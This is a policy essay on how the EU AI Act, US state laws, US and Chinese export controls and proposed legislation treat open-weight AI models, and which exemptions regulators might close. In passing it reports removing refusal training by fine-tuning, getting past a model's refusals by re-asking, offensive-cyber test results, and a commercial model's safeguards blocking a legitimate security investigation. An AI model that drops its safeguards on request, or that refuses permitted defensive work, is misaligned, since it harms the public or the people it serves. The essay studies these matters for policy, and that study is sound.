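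A developer outside the EU might instead try to avoid the Act by clearly barring people from using or distributing its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company could not rely on the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use the model. It would have to document a model it did not train and may know little about.

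### Duties after publication

Even where no exemption applies, many duties are hard to carry out once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers cannot recall released models and that users can bypass built-in safeguards, for example by fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in March. In May, researchers discover that a few hours of fine-tuning removes its safeguards and that the altered model is good at breaking into hospital networks. The systemic-risk duties apply in full, so the developer has to keep assessing and reducing the risk. But it cannot see what people ask the model when they run it on their own machines, and it may not know who has a copy. It can take the file off its website and release a safer version, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone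 planning an attack will keep the old one.

The people who altered the model are unlikely to have a provider's duties either, because their fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original compute. They may have duties if they build the model into a regulated system, but a criminal group will not register such a system.

A developer can disable a model for everyone if it keeps the weights private, but not if it has published them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

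Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, this can stop the provider from distributing more copies, but it cannot retrieve existing ones. Regulators must therefore rely mainly on duties that a developer can complete before publication, such as testing how the model behaves after someone removes its safeguards. If the Commission designates an open model as a systemic risk after its release, the developer acquires the full set of duties when it is too late to perform some of them.

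### California and New York

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an exemption for open-weight models. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under both, so the developer must publish the same report as a developer that sells access to a closed model. A large developer also needs the same safety framework.

A few provisions work differently for open models. California's duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased weights, so it ends when the developer publishes them. Developers must also report unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, but downloading public weights requires no authorisation. If someone used an open model to cause a catastrophe, the developer would still have to report it, but would probably learn about it from the news because it would have no records of how people used the model.

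The compute threshold leaves out far more open models than any special exemption does. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. On those estimates, the two state laws do not cover any Chinese open-weight model, regardless of how many Californians download it.

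### The White House framework

The White House briefed AI companies on its voluntary testing framework in August 2026. Press reports agreed that the framework exempted open-weight models from testing before release, but differed on whose models were exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that models made by US companies were exempt. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, was about Chinese competitors' models. The headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, did not name a country.

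These accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed American models, since it would then exclude open models from both countries. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the framework this way, but it was relaying American reports, so its account is not independent confirmation. Xinhua added that other open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

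All of this comes from anonymous sources. The White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. Nobody outside the programme can check the wording without the text. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said publicly, at a conference in Las Vegas, that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

If the reports are right, the government would ask an American company for early access to a closed model that is exceptionally good at hacking, but not to an equally capable model whose weights the company planned to publish. The June order that created the programme was a response to cyber risk, which the open model also carries. The framework is not a law, but by the standard used for laws, excluding such a model would be a loophole. In August, the exclusion may have applied to few models that capable.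 According to the National Law Review, government evaluators judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, was about eight months behind the frontier. But the gap was narrowing, and in July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first on a major coding leaderboard.

There is no known change to the exclusion since August. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's new Super Intelligence Force, has since warned that people can use released open-source models for "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. According to Crowell & Moring, the force's report on AI risks is due within 120 days of the force's creation on 4 October, or by around the beginning of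 February 2027. The report could lead to a change of policy.

### Published technology in American export control

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A licensing officer considers who will receive the item and what they will do with it. That review makes little sense for something already available to everyone. The US Export Administration Regulations therefore generally do not cover unclassified technology or software that its owner has published, for example on a public website, without restrictions on further distribution.

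President Biden's administration kept to this principle when it first tried to control model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created control category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a closed model to many foreign customers, but could have published them online without one.

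The rule never had any practical effect. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026. The new rule states that the department never enforced the old one.

Extending licences to open-weight models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that this would destroy the core of open access. The licences would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

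In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the hardware a developer needs before it has any weights to publish. The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. If a data centre in Malaysia was already supplying such a company, it has 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

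This may limit the strength of a Chinese company's next open model. But it doesn't affect models already in circulation, and it depends on finding out who is using the chips. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported separately that Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba.

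Export controls can also apply to a model that its developer hosts, as in the June order to Anthropic. The order relied on one power over emerging technologies and another over items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. Mondaq describes it as novel both because the department treated a model as an item subject to export control and because it treated access to the model as an export. The legal argument is therefore untested. If it holds, the government can require a licence before a foreigner sends a question to a closed model, even though the same person could download an equally capable open model without permission.

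### China's draft controls

China is considering rules that would treat the same two cases in almost the opposite way. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. One entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would be covered if it had used at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The parameter test matters most now, because four Chinese models pass it and none is thought to have reached the compute threshold.

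ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints a statement from China's commerce ministry on how its proposed export controls would treat open models. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish new technology from the restricted list would need a licence, but would get it automatically and almost immediately. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through a website or programming interface without an export licence, since the technology itself would stay in China.

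The first of these provisions gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect, as ChinaTalk observes. The second may conflict with the ministry's stated aim of preventing the loss of control and improper spread of dangerous technology. The restricted list includes AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, and publishing one makes it available to everyone. If officials issue the automatic licence without examining the tool, the provision would be a loophole. Technology for generating malicious code is on the separate list of prohibited exports, so it should not qualify for a licence.

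The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October, and it applies when a company licenses model weights for use abroad. It is less certain whether the duty also applies when a company posts weights for anyone to download. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, and that companies must decide for themselves whether to register.

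## Whether exemptions for open-weight models should be closed

The EU's exemption for open-weight models removes only some documentation duties and ends once a model presents systemic risk, so closing it would do little for safety. The larger dispute is about testing before release, from which the White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. People who want to require such tests argue that:

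1. a capable open-weight model adds to the risk that closed models and other tools already create;
2. anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards;
3. a developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them;
4. testing must therefore come before publication.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says he has never wanted to ban open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

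He was responding to Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which warns against "premature restrictions on open models". By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much risk open models add and what to do about it.

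### How much risk an open model adds

Researchers call this extra risk "marginal risk." Someone who wants to break into a company's network could already use a closed model, a hacking manual or last year's open model. The marginal risk of a new open model is only the harm it makes possible beyond what those tools allow.

Most of the evidence concerns how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI compares them on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for cyber skills.

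| Estimate | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

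UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Only eight of the tasks were hard enough to need an expert with ten years' experience. UK AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It trusts the network results less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

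The evidence that the gap is closing is mixed. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to have gained ground in cyber skills. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. UK AISI also matched the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that UK AISI had seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag would actually be nearly eight months.

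Tests of Kimi K3, a July 2026 open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, show what such a gap means in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious result is an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

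Another evaluator, Irregular, reached a similar result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on a harder set of tasks.

Opponents of testing can reply that an open model adds little if attackers already have stronger closed ones. But the institutes tested the American models with their filters off, and the public can use them only with the filters on. A criminal would have to choose between Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and a stronger model that might refuse. Neither institute compared Kimi K3 with the filtered models, so the tests do not directly measure how much risk it adds.

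How much risk an open model appears to add also depends on which model it is compared with. Kimi K3 got an average of six steps further in a simulated attack than GLM-5.2, which was already public. If regulators compare each open model only with the last one, every release may look harmless even though a year of releases adds up to a large increase in risk.

The simulated network has no defenders and contains an attack route its designers built in, so it is easier to attack than a well-run company. Evidence from real software is more worrying. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing how much the same work would cost using a closed model or a human expert.

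The case for large marginal risk in biology depends more on prediction. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. These results suggest that useful advice will become available without filters. They don't show how much more likely an untrained person would be to make a pathogen with an open model than with a textbook, because growing and handling a virus also takes equipment and practical skill. UK AISI warns against applying its estimate of the cyber lag to other fields.

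Amodei's argument about biology rests mainly on the size of the possible harm. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. This worry is a reason to test for biological risk before anyone has measured it precisely, but it doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous.

### Safeguards under the user's control

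Developers cannot monitor or block people who run their own copies of an open-weight model, so the main protection left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to UK AISI, people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

In practice, the testers seldom found safeguards to reverse. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some cyber tasks, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks, although it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. Being hard to trick protects a business whose AI agent reads a malicious email, but it doesn't protect anyone from a person who has their own copy of the model and can retrain it.

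The letter's signatories reply that closed models are not safe either, since people can break into them or misuse them, and outsiders may not notice when they fail. The incidents of July 2026 support this. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness once it learns of it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both changed or paused their systems after those incidents.

Better training might make safeguards more durable. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training and suggests that such methods may make open models safer. If a method worked, a test before release could confirm it, and the developer could then publish the model with much less risk.

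### What publication makes permanent

Neither side disputes that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. In UK AISI's view, this makes the risk of misuse persistent, but it also benefits customers, because a developer cannot change or withdraw a model they have already downloaded. When the US government's export order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, its customers lost access at once, while a hospital running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

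A fixed set of weights may also become less dangerous with time, because a model is less useful to attackers once software makers have patched the flaws it can find. However, some organisations are slow to install patches, and people can make an old model stronger by training it further or letting it work for longer. Time reduces the danger even less when a model gives good advice on biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way software makers fix flaws in code.

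Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a reason to accept some delay beforehand. Suppose a month of testing costs a developer and its users $200 million, and publishing a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of harm. Suppose also that testing catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and prevents the harm from those it catches. Testing is then worth the delay if more than one model in 200 is dangerous. It would not be worth the delay for a small model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm. Nobody knows the real figures, but any plausible ones favour testing only models above some level of capability.

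### Whether tests would work

A test of an open model has to cover what people can do with it after publication. The tester should remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, because an attacker may do the same. The test should also allow for better tools that don't exist yet. This is harder than testing a closed model, which its developer can retest and change later.

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so outsiders can produce useful results within a week. But the two bodies ran only a few tests, all on cyber skills, and based their estimate of overall cyber capability on one benchmark. They also had no power to delay the release. Moonshot has since published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed.

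A testing law must also say what happens if a model fails. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but users of an open model may be able to undo any fix, so the same test could stop its developer from publishing it. Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category, but his proposal could still keep the most capable ones closed. By contrast, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the "world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," as Fortune (2026) reports.

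### The case for openness

Supporters of the exemptions point first to the benefits of open models. Researchers can study how a model works inside only if they have its weights, and UK AISI's transparency team depends on such access for some of its work. A developer could share the weights privately, but it would then choose which researchers could examine the model and could end their access if it disliked the results.

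Open models also help with defence. After the July breach, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model, according to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

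The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need immediate access to a capable model without filters. It doesn't show that they need the strongest models to be public, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and was still good enough. Developers of closed models could also meet some of the need by approving security teams in advance to use versions with fewer restrictions.

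Supporters of openness often compare open-weight models with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison holds for accidental faults, because users want the repaired version, but it is weaker for deliberate misuse, because people who want to make a weapon have no reason to install a safer version.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered a different answer to misuse in 2024, arguing that governments and companies with more computing power could use their own AI to counter less sophisticated attackers, according to TIME. This may work where the defender can act centrally, as when an email provider blocks fraudulent messages for all its users. It is less convincing where thousands of small hospitals must each defend themselves, or for biological attacks.

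The economic benefits are easier to establish. A start-up can adapt an open model without paying for its own training run, and a law firm can use one without sending clients' documents to another company. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full-length run of UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices also help attackers, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far through the network.

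Zuckerberg's main concern is power. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. The remaining question is how much a testing requirement would reduce these benefits. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, warning of "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", but he was talking about a ban. A test that applied only to a few of the strongest new models would leave existing open models available.

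Supporters of openness can also argue that people should be free to publish information. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to describe as speech, since nobody can learn the author's ideas by reading billions of numbers. But researchers exchange and study weights, so a law that required official permission to publish them would probably face a challenge in court. Requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results would restrict publication less than requiring permission.

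### Kimi K3 and the foreign-model objection

Many opponents argue that new rules would bind American developers while Chinese open-weight models remained available. Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead.

Suppose Congress had required pre-release tests from 1 July 2026 but could enforce the rule only against American companies. Moonshot would still have published Kimi K3, and criminals in any country could have downloaded it. An American company with an equally capable open model would have had to wait for its test results. The delay would have barely hindered attackers, because they could have used Kimi K3 instead, so the objection is sound for models no stronger than Kimi K3.

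The objection fails for much stronger models. An open model as good as the best American closed models could do things for attackers that Kimi K3 cannot, such as gain full control of the target in about half of the browser tests. The availability of weaker foreign weights does not justify publishing that model untested. The objection therefore supports exempting only open models that add little to what is already public.

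Such an exemption would grow over time, because whenever a foreign developer published a stronger model, American developers could publish equally strong ones without testing them. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, the exemption would cover models as capable as today's best within a year.

American policy may also affect how good foreign open models become. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had evidence that Moonshot improperly distilled American models to build Kimi K3. China rejects claims that its developers have used distillation unfairly. Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it, and he wants tighter controls on distillation and chips. If he is right, tighter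 controls would lengthen the lag and make American testing rules more effective.

Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do much less. Amodei points out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg also thinks restricting access to foreign open models is not an effective solution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has instead raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

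Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would serve China's interests too. China's draft export controls would not provide that cooperation in their present form, since companies would automatically get licences to publish open models.

### Rules short of a ban

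Legislators could exempt only small models. This would protect most students, hobbyists and start-ups, and spare models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop. But size is an unreliable sign of safety. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling a larger model, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the most advanced models within a year. Legislators would therefore need a further rule for small models that turn out to be dangerous.

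Lawmakers could instead put duties on companies that host open models for others or use them on a large scale. A cloud company could screen requests to Kimi K3 just as Anthropic screens requests to Claude. These duties would partly answer the foreign-model objection, because American law can reach an American host wherever the model came from. They would also leave developers free to publish their models. They would not cover people who run a model on their own machines, and more people will be able to do so as small models improve. The duties would have to be light enough for small firms, or Godfrey's complaint would apply to them too.

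In a staged release, the developer offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, leaving 11 days between the launch and the planned publication. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model it sells. The waiting period lets outsiders test the model and defenders repair the flaws the model finds, while researchers and customers still get the weights eventually. But 11 days is very short for a hospital that takes months to update its computers. A longer wait would better address the safety concern but add to the delay that concerns Zuckerberg. Monitoring a hosted model also cannot reveal everything that people will do once they can retrain it.

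Amodei proposes giving open and closed models the same tests above a certain level of capability. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has also called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Applying tests only above a capability threshold addresses the objection that small developers would suffer, and it doesn't assume that openness itself is dangerous. Zuckerberg has accepted part of this reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), he said in 2024 that it might not be safe to open-source a model if AI capabilities changed significantly.

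National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross opposes this kind of regulation because he thinks any rules would be out of date within 48 hours, The Straits Times reports. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that requires testing and lets an expert body update the tests. Bessent has proposed an independent agency like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. AI companies would have a significant say over the new agency's safety reviews. Such an agency could change its tests quickly, but the companies might use their influence to make the tests easier.

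The best-supported option is to combine common tests with staged release for models clearly stronger than any whose weights are already public. An American developer of such a model would offer it as a hosted service, let outsiders test a version without safeguards, and publish the weights if they found no serious new danger. For a model no stronger than Kimi K3, the developer would only need to show that the model added little to what attackers could already download. The rule would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a more dangerous model, but it would stop an American company from publishing one first without any check.

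## Closing exemptions through legislation and enforcement

Mandatory testing would close one gap, the lack of any check before a developer publishes a powerful model's weights. Other gaps need different tools, some of which regulators already have. The table lists the tools from lightest to heaviest.

| Tool | Who acts | Gap it can close | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive guidance | Regulator | An unclear term | Cannot override the statute |
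| Designation of a single model | European Commission | A dangerous general-purpose model below the compute threshold | Someone has to notice the model first |
| Delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | A threshold that technology has overtaken | Covers harmless models along with dangerous ones |
| Statutory definition | Legislature | A term that lawmakers left open or worded too broadly | Slow to change |
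| Registration | Legislature | Developers the regulator doesn't know about | Does not show what a model can do |
| Independent audit | Legislature | Claims that nobody outside the company checks | Applies only to developers the law already covers |
| Anti-circumvention clause | Legislature | Rearranging a model or company to escape a duty | Cannot foresee every arrangement |
| Emergency order or training licence | Legislature, then a minister or agency | Danger before release | Needs evidence that officials may not have |

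### Tools the European Commission already has

Guidance is the quickest way to close an exemption. The Commission could state that it will treat an internal coding agent as "put into service" once staff in the EU use it for ordinary work. Companies would then know what to expect, although the EU's Court of Justice could still read the Act differently. Guidance can also create exemptions. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, but the Commission recently excused passages of 200 tokens or fewer. Lawyers at Slaughter and May see no obvious basis for this exception in the Act.

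Article 51 lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power is suited to a model that is dangerous despite a modest training run. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

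Suppose a start-up uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a model and sells it to 15,000 European businesses. If tests show that it can attack networks almost as well as the model it was distilled from, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk, and the start-up would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission would have much less information on which to base a designation if a company used its model only internally.

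The Commission cannot designate a specialised model as posing systemic risk. Slaughter and May's lawyers give the example of a model that only finds security flaws in critical software. Such a model could be riskier than many general-purpose models, but the systemic-risk rules would not apply to it. The EU could add such models to the Act's list of prohibited practices, as it did with nudification apps, but that would require new legislation and would ban them outright instead of making them safer.

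The Commission could use a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power in the statute, to change the compute threshold or add benchmarks for high-impact capabilities. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the start-up's model, but also every harmless general-purpose model whose training compute falls between the two figures. New benchmarks would be more precise if the tests were good and developers could not easily train their models to do badly on them.

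### Definitions, registration and audits

When a statute's own wording, such as a definition, creates a loophole, legislators have to change the wording. For example, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published an earlier draft in June 2026 called the Great American AI Act, which placed its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum, called this revenue test the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The FRONTIER Act, the July version of the bill, has a basic tier with no revenue test, so any developer that passes the compute threshold must report safety incidents.

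The fix is only partial, although the essay presents it as complete. A rich laboratory that sells nothing would have to report an incident, but it probably still wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or undergo audits, and it wouldn't have to report on a model it never deployed.

Registration is cheap and helps with a more basic problem, since officials cannot question a company they have never heard of. New York's register will list large developers but not the models they use internally. The register would close more of the gap if each entry also gave the date a company first used a new frontier model internally. Officials would then know when to ask for test results, and companies would reveal few trade secrets.

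Auditors can check whether a company's reports are true. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit. In an annual compliance audit, an outsider would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Because a company with a weak framework could easily pass, the largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. About five companies would be in this group, according to an estimate in the forum essay.

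The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would have to rely heavily on their own judgement, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of mass casualties. The developer would also choose and pay its assessor. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives allows officials to revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, which gives the assessor a reason not to be lenient.

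### Anti-circumvention clauses

An anti-circumvention clause applies a duty to conduct that would otherwise avoid it on a technicality. The wash-sale rule in American tax law is a simple example. Without the rule, an investor whose shares had lost $10,000 in value could sell them on 20 December, claim the loss on her tax return and buy them back the next day, having given up almost nothing. The rule disallows the loss if she buys substantially identical shares within 30 days before or after the sale, and tax officials don't have to prove why she did it.

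AI law could use a similar rule for companies under common control. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25. Each is below California's threshold, but their total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. A clause that added up affiliates' compute would make the result a frontier model, whatever the group's reason for dividing the work.

The wash-sale rule also shows the weakness of such clauses. It applies only to stock and securities, so for years investors could sell bitcoin at a loss and buy it back within minutes. A clause about affiliates would likewise miss two independent companies that divided the work by contract. Legislators could write a broader clause against any arrangement meant to avoid the law, but officials would have to prove the company's motive, which is difficult.

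The EU already has some protection against evasion. The AI Act's rule on output used in the EU is partly meant to stop organisations from sending data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, officials would assess a system as a whole even if its provider has split it into parts. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified copies of a suspended model, including compressed and merged versions. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them evade it.

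### Emergency orders and training licences

An emergency order can stop a model that is already dangerous, whether or not the developer has released it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within another 30 days and justify the order with evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

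These powers are strong, but the Secretary can use them only after learning of the danger. One such warning would come from verification organisations, which must refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Smaller developers would have no verification organisation monitoring them, so the Secretary would not receive this kind of warning about them.

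A licence for training runs would apply earlier. Before starting a run above some amount of compute, a developer would have to show officials how it would contain the model, protect the weights and decide when to stop. This could close the gap for models that developers never intend to release. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. But unlike a drug regulator, which can examine a known substance, an AI regulator would have to decide before the model existed. It would therefore have to judge the developer's precautions rather than the model's measured abilities.

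None of the main laws in the EU or the United States requires a licence for large training runs. A mistaken refusal could delay valuable work for months, and most large runs have so far caused no known public harm. For now, the case for emergency orders combined with audits is stronger than the case for licensing every large run, because an order restricts only the developer whose model has given officials a reason to act.

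A power to block releases would do less to limit companies' internal use of models. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters account, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with such a power. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. Unless the duty of care covers internal use, a company could keep running a model that the government had barred it from releasing.

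### The enforcement record

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

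The first known enforcement step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent providers formal requests for information. These requests may lead to a case, but they are not findings that anyone has broken the law. It is uncertain whether the Commission has since taken a formal decision against a provider or imposed a fine, or whether California's Attorney General has brought any action under SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

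The EU's grace period delays enforcement further. A provider that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If one company released a model on 30 July 2025 and a competitor released an equally capable one on 4 August, the competitor has had to comply since release and has faced possible fines since August 2026. The Commission cannot enforce the same duties for the first company's model until August 2027.

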